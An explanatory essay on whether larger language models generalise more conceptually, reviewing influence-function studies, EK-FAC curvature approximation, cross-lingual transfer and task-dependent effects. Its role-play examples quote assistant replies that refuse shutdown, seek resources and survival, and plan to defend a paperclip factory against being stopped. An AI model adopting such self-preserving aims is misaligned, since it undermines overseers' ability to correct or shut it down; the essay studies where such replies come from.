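# Do larger language models generalise more conceptually? Training-data influence and other interpretability evidence across model sizes

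## What influence functions measure and what counts as conceptual generalisation

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it by training on a very large collection of text. When the model answers a question or completes a program, some passages in that collection did more than others to make that output likely. These passages may share words with the query, or they may make the same argument or describe a similar situation in different words. Do larger models learn less from texts that share words with a query and more from texts that share its meaning? The question goes back largely to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), by Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic and the University of Toronto. The paper found that the most influential passages mostly shared words with the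 query for a small model, and themes for a model about sixty times its size.

### Parameters, tokens, loss and gradients

A model's size is its number of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Grosse and colleagues studied four models, with roughly 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. These models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

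Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the model predicts badly. The loss on each token in a training sequence is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, given the tokens before it. A probability of 1 in 2 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 1 in 100 gives a loss of about 4.6. The loss on a sequence is the sum of the losses on its tokens.

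The gradient of the loss on a text gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training takes many small steps in the opposite direction. If two texts have gradients that point in roughly the same direction, a training step on one text also makes the other more probable. Influence functions refine this observation.

### From a counterfactual to a score

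Training data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's output. Here the output is represented by a query, which consists of a prompt and a completion, such as a request that an AI assistant consent to being shut down and the assistant's refusal. The quantity to explain is $f(\theta)$, the log probability that the model gives to the completion after the prompt, where $\theta$ is all the model's parameters.

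The obvious way to test a passage's influence on $f$ is to add it to the training data or remove it, retrain the model, and see how much $f$ changes. Rohit and Laird (2024), in *Importance of training data points*, describe retraining without the example as the standard measure of its importance, but say this takes too much compute for modern datasets because each passage needs its own training run. An influence function estimates the change in $f$ without retraining. The statistician Frank Hampel introduced the technique in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017.

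Suppose that training has found the parameters $\theta^*$ at which the average loss over all $N$ training sequences is lowest. Add a sequence $z$ with a small weight $\epsilon$; an ordinary extra copy has weight $1/N$. The lowest point shifts a little. At the old lowest point the average loss had zero slope, and at the new one the slope of the average loss must cancel the weighted slope of the loss on $z$. For a small shift $\Delta$, the slope of the average loss at the new point is about $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the curvature, or Hessian: it records how sharply the average loss bends in each direction. So

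$$H\Delta \approx -\epsilon\,\nabla L(z), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \Delta \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1}\nabla L(z).$$

Multiplying this shift by the gradient of $f$ gives the change in the query's log-probability. Dividing by $\epsilon$ then gives the influence of $z$ on the query:

$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

The training gradient $\nabla L(z)$ describes how the passage pushes on the parameters, and the inverse curvature determines how far they move in response. They move far where the loss is flat but hardly at all where it curves sharply, because moving there would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the training data. The query gradient $\nabla f$ measures how much that movement affects the completion.

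Influence functions give a first-order (linear) approximation around the model's current state, so adding a passage and removing it give the same number with opposite signs. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes the method as "inherently a local reweighting analysis". *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) showed that the scores often match real retraining poorly in neural networks, but agree much better with a modified procedure that keeps the model close to its trained state.

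A positive score means that adding the passage makes the completion more likely. The formula has a minus sign because training raises $f$, a log-probability, and lowers $L$, a loss. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses the loss on the query in place of $f$, so it needs no minus sign and its scores have the same meaning. Koh and Liang's original version has the opposite sign, so the sign convention is worth checking before comparing scores across studies.

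Grosse and colleagues take a score of 1 to mean that adding one copy of the passage raises the log-probability of the whole completion by 1, which multiplies its probability by $e$, about 2.7. A completion with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would rise to 2.7 in 1,000. The formula gives a rate per unit of weight, so on this reading the score has to include the weight of a single copy, $1/N$. Actual scores are usually far smaller. On the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and no passage scored above 1 in the eight queries whose distribution they plotted. They conclude from this that many passages together produced each completion.

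Not every later study uses this unit. Sindlinger and colleagues scale all gradients to the same length, which makes the score a cosine similarity between −1 and 1. This prevents passages with unusually large gradients from dominating the ranking, but the score can then only rank passages and no longer predicts a change in log-probability.

### Approximating the curvature

The curvature is the hard part of the formula to compute. It is a matrix with one entry for every pair of parameters, about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ for a 52-billion-parameter model, and the work of inverting a matrix grows with the cube of its width. An exact inverse may not exist. Some changes to a large network's parameters don't affect the loss, and developers normally stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so the curvature can be zero or negative in some directions.

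Grosse and colleagues therefore replace $H$ with the Gauss-Newton Hessian $G$, a close relative whose curvature is never negative, and add a small positive damping term $\lambda$, so the formula contains $(G + \lambda I)^{-1}$. Damping adds $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. In a direction with a curvature of 0.001, a push of size 1 moves the parameters by 1,000 without damping and by about 10 with $\lambda = 0.1$. In a direction with a curvature of 100, the same damping has almost no effect. Bae and colleagues note that damping is equivalent to a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters. In the 2023 experiments, $\lambda$ was one tenth of the average curvature in each layer.

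To reduce the size of the matrix, EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) first treats each layer of the network separately, ignoring interactions between layers. In a layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs, the gradient for a single token is the product of two much shorter lists: the activations entering the layer and the error signals coming back from the output. EK-FAC gathers statistics on each list separately, which gives one $M \times M$ matrix and one $P \times P$ matrix instead of a matrix with $(MP)^2$ entries. With a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs, two matrices of a million entries each replace one with a trillion. This approximation assumes that activations and error signals vary independently, which is not quite true. The eigenvalue correction partly compensates by remeasuring how strongly gradients vary along each direction defined by the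 two small matrices.

The same structure shows what makes one text influence another. Consider one layer and one token from each text, with activations $a$ and $a'$, error signals $s$ and $s'$, and the two small matrices $A$ and $S$. Leaving out the damping and the eigenvalue correction, the score is

$$(a^{\top} A^{-1} a')\,(s^{\top} S^{-1} s').$$

The influence score for two texts multiplies the similarity of their activations, which depend on the context so far, by the similarity of their error signals, which depend heavily on the next token. The score is high when the model represents the two contexts similarly and its predictions need similar corrections.

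EK-FAC needs to be fitted only once per model. After that, each query requires one vector, and a passage's score is the dot product of that vector with the passage's gradient. Grosse and colleagues considered only the weights of the multilayer perceptrons, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. In most experiments they scanned at least 10 million training sequences, so "the most influential passage" means the most influential among those scanned. Later, *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* introduced a method that searches a full corpus of over 160 billion tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model, and *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) introduced one that does not use the curvature matrix.

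### Token-level and theme-level influence

Influence scores rank training passages, and someone then has to classify those passages. Token-level influence comes from passages that share words or short strings with the query but not its meaning, while theme-level influence comes from passages that share the query's subject, reasoning or situation but little of its wording. Theme-level influence is supposed to reveal conceptual generalisation, which is the ability to apply what a model learned from one text to another that shares its meaning or method but not its surface form.

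One of the 2023 examples illustrates both token-level and theme-level influence. The query is a school maths problem about a girl who sells clips to her friends. For the 810-million-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues show a legal text about the clips on a lift cable, which is plainly token-level. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they show a passage that works out an average step by step, which looks theme-level. But that average is a number of friends, and the word "friends" also appears in the query, so the match may be partly token-level. Other cases are even harder to classify.

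Influence that persists across translation is the easiest kind to classify. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English passages for two queries at each model size, translated the queries into Korean and Turkish, and scored the same passages again. The influence was negligible at 810 million parameters and grew with model size. Apart from names and numerals, the translated queries share almost no words with the English passages, so any remaining influence can hardly come from shared wording and counts as theme-level. A loss of influence is weaker evidence that a model lacks theme-level generalisation. The small model's top passages for the shutdown query ranked highly because they shared English strings with it, so translation would have reduced their influence whatever the model could do with Korean.

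To study paraphrase, Grosse and colleagues wrote artificial training sentences about an invented country, Astrobia, whose first president was Zorald Pfaff. The query's prompt named the office, and its completion was Pfaff's name. Reworded sentences kept their influence as long as the meaning survived and the name came after the description. Influence fell to almost nothing when the researchers deleted the name. It also fell when the name came first, and what remained was just as large after they cut the rest of the statement, so it came from the name alone. The transfer was therefore conceptual for the prompt but literal for the completion. This is unsurprising because influence depends on the product of two similarities, one between contexts and one between error signals. The model can represent differently worded contexts alike, but the error signals agree mainly where the same token comes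 next. A reworded passage can reasonably count as theme-level if changing its meaning lowers its score, as it did here, but "little shared wording" then has to exempt the completion.

Code raises a different difficulty, because programs that use the same method also tend to share keywords. One query was a binary search, a standard way to find an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range, with its variables renamed to uninformative single letters. The passage shown for the smallest model repeats those letters. Among the top passages for the largest was a binary search in another programming language, with ordinary variable names. It shares the method, so it counts as theme-level. It also shares "while", "if", "return" and the arithmetic of halving, most of which any binary search will contain. A fair test compares it with code that has the same keywords but a different method.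 Such code ranked above it. The higher-ranked passages, which Grosse and colleagues skipped to show the more interesting one, included a sorting program and ordinary conditional statements. The largest model's influences therefore matched the theme of programming somewhat more reliably than the particular algorithm.

Neither definition covers grammar. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained five small models of about 67 million parameters each and looked for training sentences that supported 15 grammatical regularities without containing them directly. In an example from Sindlinger and colleagues, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model to prefer "the boy hurt himself". Dai and colleagues measured shared vocabulary with BM25, a standard text-search score that depends only on shared words. The influential sentences scored only 1.15 to 1.33 times as high as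 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency, but they met the structural conditions for the regularity, wholly or in part, at a median of 4.7 times the random rate. Retraining confirmed the influence, since removing the top 60,000 of these sentences lowered accuracy on unseen test pairs by a median of about 12 percentage points more than removing random ones did.

These sentences share the query's structure, but not its topic and few of its words, so they don't fit a classification that only covers shared words and shared themes. They appeared in models less than a tenth the size of the smallest one in the 2023 work. The test design probably made them easier to detect. Each test compares two nearly identical sentences, and the score averages over several hundred such pairs, which should cancel much of the effect of particular words. A query made of one prompt and one completion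 doesn't allow this cancellation.

The most common difficulty is a passage that shares both topic and words with the query. For the query "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index", the passages shown for the smallest and the largest model both discuss inflation and name the index. We cannot tell from either text whether the topic or the wording produced the influence. Sindlinger and colleagues note more generally that a high score may come from some other feature of the passage that merely accompanies the one under study. Their results on factual queries support this. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66 per cent of the ten most influential sentences per query mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects (Paris without France, say), and 19 per cent mentioned both. A sentence about Paris is on topic for a question about the capital of France, but it also shares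 a word with it.

Splitting a passage's influence score among its tokens, as Grosse and colleagues did, helps show where the influence comes from. For example, a text about the band Nickelback ranked high for a comic query that mentioned the band, and in the small model almost all of its influence came from the overlapping words. The split is only a rough guide, because the gradient at each token also carries information from the rest of the sequence. Controlled rewriting, as with the Astrobia sentences, gives better evidence. Without it, a passage that overlaps with the query in both wording and meaning should not count as evidence for either surface or conceptual generalisation.

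### Three claims that are easily confused

"Larger models generalise more conceptually" can mean at least three things. Applied to training texts, it means that the passages with the highest influence scores become more thematic as models grow. Applied to internal representations, it means that larger models' activations encode meaning more and wording less. Applied to behaviour, it means that larger models do better when a familiar problem comes in an unfamiliar form.

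*Tracing model outputs to the training data*, Anthropic's summary of the 2023 work, presents thematically related influential sequences as a sign that a model "has acquired higher-level concepts or representations". It describes the change in influential texts as patterns of generalisation becoming more abstract with scale. Influence and representation are connected because similar activations are one of the two ingredients of a high influence score. A model that represents a Korean and an English sentence alike will therefore tend to transfer influence between them. But the score also depends on the error signals and the curvature, and a change in either can change the list of top passages.

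The link to behaviour is weaker still. A model might handle more rewordings because its training text contained more of them, without generalising further from any single passage. Influence scores could also show no transfer where behaviour does. Grosse and colleagues caution that a model could learn to generalise a fact to a reversed word order through processes during training that influence functions do not detect, because they are computed around the finished parameters. Evidence for one claim makes the others more likely but does not establish them, so each needs its own evidence.

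There are three plausible views on whether larger models generalise more conceptually. The first is that as models grow, the most influential training examples shift from those that share words with the query to those that share its themes, and that this happens for most kinds of query. The second is that size has this effect on some tasks, such as reasoning and role-play, but much less on others, such as recalling a fact. The third is that no general trend has been shown yet, because the comparisons cover few models and selected examples, and rely on scores that may not be equally accurate at every size.

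## The case that larger models generalise more conceptually across the board

On the strongest reading of the 2023 results, influence becomes more thematic as models grow, whatever the task. Grosse and colleagues list this among their main findings: "Larger models consistently generalize at a more abstract level than smaller models." Anthropic's summary describes a "general trend" across all the examples. In the 2023 talk *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse called it probably the "most consistent finding" of the project.

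Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) later built on the claim in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They cite it as an established result and then compare two models of their own, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Whether the claim is established depends on how the original comparison worked.

### The design of the 2023 comparison

Grosse and colleagues compared four models, ranging from 810 million to 52 billion parameters. These had been pretrained to predict text but had not had the further training, called fine-tuning, that turns a model into an assistant. Many of the queries, however, came from conversations with an assistant, a fine-tuned model larger than any of the four. The scores therefore show which training texts made an assistant's reply more probable before fine-tuning, but not why the assistant gave that reply rather than another.

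For each query, the researchers looked for influential passages of 512 tokens. Computing the gradient of every passage in a training corpus takes about as much compute as training the model, so they needed to narrow the search. They first tried shortlisting the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the query. Grosse said in his talk that this didn't work because it missed passages that resemble a query only in meaning. It would also have been nearly useless for comparing model sizes, since every shortlisted passage would already have shared words with the query.

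For most of their searches, they scanned unfiltered text instead and used the shortlist to decide how much to scan. From the distribution of scores, they estimated that for most queries, about 5 million random passages would include ten as influential as the shortlist's top ten. They then scanned at least 10 million passages (roughly 5 billion tokens). To make this feasible, they computed each passage's gradient once and compared it with about 50 compressed queries at a time.

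At all four model sizes, the scores cover only the multilayer perceptrons, which hold most of a model's parameters. They therefore miss any influence through the weights of attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens.

### Role-play, parody, maths and code

In the shutdown query, an assistant refuses to consent to its own shutdown. The 810-million-parameter model's top 20 passages all share short strings with the query but have little or nothing to do with its subject. One is a news report about an Israeli coalition government that "has no right to continue existing". The 52-billion-parameter model's top passage comes from the novel *2010: Odyssey Two*, in which the computer Hal enjoys working with people and asks why the crew cannot stay. The next describes a man dying of thirst in a desert, too weak to crawl away from a snake.

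The Hal passage shares the words "I enjoy" with the query, so its influence may be partly token-level. The desert passage doesn't contain that phrase or involve an AI. Grosse and colleagues regard its influence as a striking case of abstract generalisation, because the model seems to have learned about refusing shutdown from a story about a human's survival instinct.

Two other role-play queries are harder to interpret. When a user asks the assistant about its goals, it replies that it wants to acquire resources, survive and defend itself against "other hostile agents". The passage shown for the smallest model comes from a text about Minecraft, where the aim is to gather resources, survive and hold off "other hostile players". The passage for the largest model argues that a machine with a fixed purpose will want to preserve itself, because it cannot achieve the purpose if it is dead. The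 researchers class the smallest model's top passages as largely unrelated to the query. But the Minecraft sentence describes the same aims as the reply in much the same words, so that passage is arguably thematically related to the query.

The last role-play query asks how a superintelligent agent would produce a large number of paperclips, and the assistant's plan includes defending the factory against any attempt to stop production. For the smallest model, the influential passage is the word "paper" repeated. For the largest model, according to Grosse, the 20 most influential texts were all like posts on LessWrong, a forum with much writing on the dangers of AI. Many discussed the "paperclip maximiser", a thought experiment about an AI that pursues paperclips at humanity's expense. He added that the same question about staplers does not produce this kind of reply, so the behaviour depends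 on a particular word even though the influential texts share the query's theme.

This problem affects the trade query less. In that query, a user proposes that an assistant's "helpfulness module" and "harmlessness module" take turns getting their way, and the assistant objects that this would start a race to the bottom. The smallest model's passage is a comment about parody and misinformation that happens to contain the phrase "a race to the bottom". The largest model's top passage discusses how to design an AI agent's objectives so that it doesn't cause damage, using a cleaning robot as its example, and never mentions modules or a trade.

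In the parody query, a user claims to have a condition that makes false statements read as friendly ones and asks who is prime minister of Canada. The assistant answers that it is Justin Bieber, who has made Nickelback the official government band. Grosse and colleagues describe the 50 most influential passages for both model sizes. For the smallest model, all 50 contain keywords from the query, such as "Nickelback" or "ball-in-a-cup", and have no deeper connection to it. For the largest, the 50 include satire about British and American politics, fake news articles and parodies of public figures. The one they display imagines the townships of a Scottish island as rival states after Brexit. This is better evidence than a single pair of passages, because a pattern across 50 passages is less likely to be due to chance.

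The maths problem about selling clips comes from GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems. The largest model's top passage solves a trigonometry problem, and it resembles the query in solving a problem in steps. The second-ranked passage, about an average number of friends, has a more obvious link because it shares the word "friends" with the query. The smallest model's passage about lift-cable clips ranked below five others, which the researchers skipped because they only repeated tokens such as "add".

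The variables in the code queries are renamed, so a model can't recognise a binary search by a name such as "middle". The passage shown for the smallest model only repeats the query's letters, but that model's top 100 passages also contain real code. Both models draw on programs, so the difference here is one of degree, with the largest model's programs closer to the query in what they do.

The paper gives scores for the passages it displays, except in the shutdown example. The displayed passages are not always the top-scoring ones, partly because the researchers left out passages whose influence was concentrated on a few tokens.

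| Query | Passage shown for the 810-million model | Score | Passage shown for the 52-billion model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade between modules | Comment containing "a race to the bottom" | 0.681 | Designing an AI agent's objectives (top) | 0.126 |
| Parody | Remix of a Nickelback song | 2.570 | Satire about a Scottish island (one of the top 50) | 0.096 |
| Clips | Lift-cable clips (after five skipped) | 0.411 | Average number of friends (second) | 0.081 |
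| Binary search | Text repeating A, B and C | 0.149 | Binary search in Java (third) | 0.015 |
| Paperclips | The word "paper" repeated | 0.910 | Self-aware machines (fourth) | 0.075 |
| Assistant's goals | Minecraft servers | 0.229 | Machines that want to preserve themselves | 0.088 |

The larger model has the lower score in every row, by a factor of about 3 to 27. If we take the scores at face value, one more copy of the Nickelback passage would make the small model about 13 times as likely to produce the whole parody, while one more copy of the island satire would make the large model about 10 per cent more likely to do so. This fits the idea that a large model combines small contributions from many texts.

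But the scores do not measure abstraction, and comparing them across sizes is risky because a model that already assigns a completion a fairly high probability has less log-probability left to gain. Ruis and colleagues divide each score by the completion's information content (the negative logarithm of its probability) to allow this kind of comparison, but the 2023 scores have no such adjustment. The table also does not show how the large model's thematic passages scored on the small model, which is the comparison that would matter most.

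### Influence across languages

The cross-lingual experiment is the strongest part of the case because it doesn't require anyone to judge whether a passage is thematic. Grosse and colleagues scored English passages against Korean and Turkish translations of the query. Any influence that came only from a phrase such as "continue existing" should have disappeared in translation. Little besides the speaker labels stayed in English in the shutdown query.

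The English passages had negligible influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, but their influence rose with each step in size. By 52 billion parameters, according to Grosse, it was "just as strong" across languages as within English. This is the only size comparison described so far for which the paper displays results at all four sizes, so it can show a gradual change and not only a difference between two models.

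The two queries were the shutdown refusal and a simple factual statement about water. For other factual queries, such as the one about inflation, even the smallest model's top passages often contained the relevant information, so little changed visibly with size. Translation revealed a change that the English rankings would probably have hidden. This matters for the claim that the trend holds across the board, because it suggests that size may affect how a model learns facts even when the top English passages look similar.

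The experiment still has a design weakness, because it used the same passages across languages but a separate top ten for each model. The smallest model's ten passages for the shutdown query mostly matched its English strings, so they were bound to lose their influence in Korean, and a large model might well have shown the same loss on the same ten. A fairer test would score one fixed set of passages, including the Hal and desert stories, on all four models. If the small model still showed no transfer into Korean, the selection of passages could not be the reason.

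Another possible explanation is that larger models know the languages better. A small model that has barely learned Turkish will not transfer anything into it, however well it generalises between English texts. The result would then show that larger models know more languages, which is a real form of conceptual generalisation but a narrower one than the general claim requires.

Ruis and colleagues found similar transfer across languages in their models. For an English question about the world's tallest mountain, one influential document was a Portuguese news story about a young climber on Everest. For a question about the capital of Belgium, they found the answer in French and Spanish. They counted eight such cases for the 7-billion-parameter model and four for the 35-billion one. They rightly say that this difference, which runs against the 2023 trend, means nothing, because they only noticed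 foreign-language documents that shared a keyword with the question. Their examples also share names or numbers with the question, so they don't isolate meaning as well as the Korean and Turkish translations do.

### Where in the network the abstraction sits

EK-FAC treats the layers of a network as independent, so a passage's influence score is the sum of the contributions from each layer. Grosse and colleagues used this to study where in the 52-billion-parameter model influence arises, averaging each layer's contribution over the top 500 passages for each of 50 queries. The average contribution was nearly equal across layers, from the bottom of the network to the top.

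The distribution of influence across layers varied greatly between individual queries. For simple factual completions and memorised quotations, influence was concentrated in the upper layers, close to the output, while for maths, code and translation it was concentrated in the middle layers. For role-play, it was also mainly in the middle layers, with some at both ends.

The researchers then re-ranked the 10,000 highest-scoring passages from the original scan, a subset chosen to save computation, using only the lower, middle or upper third of the layers. For the query about the assistant's goals, the upper layers picked out a management text about organisations that need "to survive and thrive", a phrase from the reply. The lower layers picked out an article containing the word "superintelligent". The argument about machines preserving themselves ranked first only with the middle layers.

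The inflation query gave a similar result. The top passages for the upper and lower layers both mention the Consumer Price Index, which is the query's completion. The top passage for the middle layers doesn't mention it, but discusses other economic indicators, such as the trade deficit and consumer confidence. The 52-billion-parameter model therefore shows both token-level and theme-level influence for the same query, in different layers. A passage's overall rank depends on the sum of its influence across layers.

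This suggests that, as models grow, the middle layers might contribute more thematic influence, or the outer layers less literal influence. The published results don't settle whether either happens. The researchers found roughly similar but less consistent layer patterns in the 810-million-parameter model, and they reported searches restricted to a third of the layers only for the largest model.

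The middle layers of a large model may not do the same kind of processing as those of a small one. *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (2025) compared a 28-layer Llama model with 3 billion parameters to an 80-layer one with 70 billion. In the small model, the later layers gradually lost information about single items and simple relations as they took in more of the wider text, roughly as we would expect if abstraction increased with depth. In the large model, information about relations and analogies peaked around layers 12 to 16, fell sharply, and peaked again around layers 25 to 33.

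### From these cases to a general trend

Getting from a few queries to a claim about larger models in general takes several steps, and some are better supported than others.

This argument depends on the influence scores identifying passages that really contributed, in both the smallest and the largest models. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the modified retraining procedure described earlier, which keeps a model close to its trained state. On several small networks and an 810-million-parameter language model, EK-FAC matched the retraining results much better than a plain comparison of gradients did. They report no such check on the three larger models, so the evidence from thematic passages depends on scores that nobody had verified at that size.

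The case also depends on thematic passages being a sign of conceptual generalisation. Anthropic argues that if a model produced replies by splicing together pieces of its training text, the passages that influenced a reply should express nearly the same thoughts as the reply, rather than just share its theme.

The researchers looked for copying in the word-overlap shortlists, where they were most likely to find it. Apart from famous quotations, they found no clear case where the assistant had copied a sentence or the flow of ideas in a paragraph, which is good evidence against splicing. But a model could also learn which words tend to appear together in writing about AI risk, and passages on the right theme would then come up even if it didn't have much grasp of the ideas. The translated queries are evidence against this explanation, because associations between English words are of little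 use for predicting Korean.

For the claim to hold across the board, the change must recur across tasks that have little in common, and the evidence that it does is good. Satire, step-by-step arithmetic and a machine's wish to survive have different vocabularies and come from different kinds of text, so it is unlikely that separate causes pushed all of them in the same direction between the same two models. However, the paper describes long lists of passages for only some of these queries, and the researchers chose which examples to present.

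Establishing a trend also requires more than two model sizes. For the role-play, parody, maths and code examples, the paper shows passages from only the smallest and largest of its four models, so a steady change between 810 million and 52 billion parameters would look the same as a sudden one. The cross-lingual test covers the intermediate sizes, but for only two queries. Finally, the case requires that size itself, rather than something that changes along with it, is responsible, and that these four models are typical of others.

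A mechanism linking size to conceptual generalisation would make the general claim more convincing, because it would give a reason to expect the same shift in models that nobody has examined. Grosse and colleagues do not propose one. Their layer-based explanation for why influence depends on word order applies equally to small and large models.

An influence score is roughly the similarity between the model's representations of two contexts, multiplied by the similarity between the corrections its predictions need in those contexts. Each factor suggests a possible explanation. If larger models represent contexts with the same meaning more similarly, thematic passages will have more influence. Defenders of the general claim presumably have this mechanism in mind, and it fits the cross-lingual result well.

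The other candidate explanation is that token-level influence falls as models grow. A small model predicts a rare string such as "ball-in-a-cup" badly, so any passage containing it produces a large correction and gets a high score. A large model may already predict the string well, which would make the correction small. Thematic passages would then rank higher even if their own influence had not grown.

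The scores in the table are compatible with this, since the highest belong to literal matches on the small model and the thematic passages on the large model all score low. Ranking passages separately at each size cannot distinguish the two mechanisms, but scoring the same thematic passages at every size could. If the second mechanism explains most of the change, larger models depend less on wording but do not necessarily generalise further from any one text.

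### Other comparisons of model sizes

Behavioural evidence from before 2023, which does not rely on influence scores, also supports the general claim. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) studied a shortcut in which a model judges two texts to be related because they share words. They tested it in three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, detecting paraphrases and answering questions about a passage. Larger models were much less prone to the shortcut, and they traced the difference to the pretrained model. Longer training also led models to stop using the shortcut, so size was not the only factor.

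The closest follow-up with influence functions is by Ruis and colleagues, who also used EK-FAC. They compared 7-billion and 35-billion-parameter models trained on the same data, and scored the same 5 million documents for both. Both models also answered the same 20 questions about the slope of a line between two points, so this comparison of sizes is more controlled than most of the 2023 examples. However, the completions were not identical, because each model answered in its own words.

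They looked for documents that explain how to calculate a slope, in code or mathematical notation. For the smaller model, such documents appeared among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions, 38 times in total. For the larger model, they appeared for all 20 questions, 51 times in total. Those 51 appearances came from only 8 different documents, compared with 18 documents for the smaller model's 38. The larger model seems to have relied on the same few explanations, whatever the numbers in the question.

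Correlations in documents' influence across questions support this interpretation. If a model learns a method from a document, the document should help with every question that needs the method. Ruis and colleagues found that a document's influence on one slope question predicted its influence on another, most strongly in the larger model. The correlation mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning. Some of the correlation between slope questions seemed to come from answer formatting, but most came from the shared method.

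A broader look at the same rankings shows much less change. The researchers had another language model label how each question's top 500 documents related to it. Between the 7-billion and the 35-billion-parameter model, the count for mathematics that calculates the slope of an equation rose from 2,921 to 3,745, while the count for code that calculates the slope between two numbers fell from 1,633 to 1,150. If larger models generalised more conceptually across the board, the count for text that mentions a slope without explaining how to calculate it should have fallen, because that label is the closest to token-level influence. It rose slightly, from 1,677 to 1,936.

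These labels are rough, and one document could receive several. Still, they suggest that the top 500 documents were similar in kind for both models, even though the top 100 contained more explanations for the larger model. The two models may also be too close in size to reveal much. The larger is five times the size of the smaller, compared with 64 times in the 2023 study, and both are bigger than the second-smallest model in that study. If most of the shift happens below 7 billion parameters, this comparison would miss it.

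Evidence from much smaller models is mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens and examined four grammatical patterns. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", models trained on little data drew mostly on sentences with the same construction. With more data, related constructions became more prominent. The researchers see this as agreeing with the 2023 trend, but they expect less change for patterns that reduce to a fixed form, such as "there are few cars".

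Their result may not be about model size. They used one architecture for all training sets of up to 1.3 billion tokens and a larger one for bigger sets, so over most of the range only the amount of data changed. They also used a single random seed, although influence scores can vary between training runs.

Dai and colleagues show that influence goes beyond shared words even in small models. They removed the sentences that their 67-million-parameter models relied on for a grammatical pattern and, in a separate run, sentences chosen only for sharing vocabulary with the test items. Accuracy fell further when they removed the influential sentences. The effect was also specific to the pattern, as removing the sentences for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 percentage points and on other patterns by 0.3. Since even very small models generalise beyond wording in grammar,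 any general trend with size must be in how much models do this or in which abstractions they can learn.

*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), subtitled "Data Influences Models Consistently Across Scale", is a possible counterweight, but such consistency need not contradict the 2023 findings. A change to a whole dataset could affect small and large models in much the same way, even if the few top-ranked passages for a single query differ completely between them.

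## The case that the effect of size depends on the task

The examples supporting the general claim come mostly from role-play, satire, maths and code, where a model can learn something useful from a text on another subject. A story about a man dying in a desert can show how a character who wants to survive behaves, and a worked calculation of an average can show how to solve a word problem in steps. Recalling a fact is different, because a model can't learn that Brussels is the capital of Belgium from a text about Paris or Madrid.

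This suggests a second position, that increasing model size shifts influence towards thematically related training data when a reusable method or pattern solves the task, but changes little when the answer is a stored string, such as a name, a date or a well-known sentence. Some of the evidence comes from the same 2023 paper that supports the general claim.

### Facts and quotations in the 2023 study

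For simple factual queries, Grosse and colleagues found that the top 100 passages often contained the information needed to complete the statement, at every model size. In their example, the inflation query, the passages shown for the smallest and largest models both contain the fact, though the first comes from an economics text and the second is a jumble of exam material about economic growth. The score falls from 0.122 to 0.055, a factor of about 2. For the role-play, parody, maths and code queries with published scores, the factor was between 3 and 27.

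For famous quotations, the most influential passages changed even less with model size. The researchers picked six quotations that the assistant could complete, including the Gettysburg Address and the opening line of *Anna Karenina*, and scanned unfiltered training text for each. In every model they examined, the 100 most influential passages all contained text nearly identical to the quotation. For the *Anna Karenina* line, the 52-billion-parameter model's most influential passage is a review that quotes the line while discussing a different novel.

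The top passages for these two quotations are both exact matches, but the score is 0.452 for the Gettysburg Address and 0.009 for Tolstoy, so a low score doesn't mean that the influence is abstract. The scores may differ because the Gettysburg completion is much longer, or because the model already predicts the Tolstoy line so confidently that another copy adds almost nothing.

Grosse and colleagues ran the quotation queries to check that influence functions can detect memorisation at all, not to compare model sizes. The queries show that a large model can still depend on exact wording, so the general claim should not say "consistently" without an exception. But they are an extreme case, because the best source for a sentence that must be reproduced word for word is the sentence itself, and a larger model has no more abstract source to use instead. Ordinary facts are a better test because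 people can state them in many ways.

### Word order

Grosse and colleagues noticed another kind of literalness when they traced which training passages influenced the model on the statement that the first President of the United States was George Washington. The most influential passages consistently contained both the office and the name, with the office first. The Astrobia sentences described earlier were one of their two tests of whether this order mattered.

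The other test used a made-up substance called gleem, "composed of hydrogenium and oxium". Again, a complete statement with the answer first had no more influence than the answer alone. Influence functions therefore detected no sign that the model learned anything about the relation from a reversed sentence. Using invented facts ensures that the model has not already learned them, though the researchers report similar patterns for real facts.

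The same happened with translation. One query was an English paragraph about playing frisbee with a dog, followed by a Mandarin translation. Most of the 100 most influential passages for the 52-billion-parameter model were also English text followed by Mandarin. The researchers report that swapping the two languages within these passages reduced influence by at least a factor of ten. The example they print shows a drop of only about a factor of four, from 0.116 to 0.030. The Mandarin text alone scored 0.020, so most of the influence that remained after the swap probably didn't depend on the English. They saw the same trend at other model sizes.

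They suggest a mechanism in which a language model processes the words it has read from the bottom layers upwards, but has to form its detailed prediction of the next words in the top layers. When a training sentence ends with "George Washington", the model predicts the name, so training changes how the top layers produce it. When the sentence begins with the name, the model reads it, so training changes how the lower layers represent it. The layers don't share weights, so changing the lower layers has no direct effect on the top ones, or vice versa.

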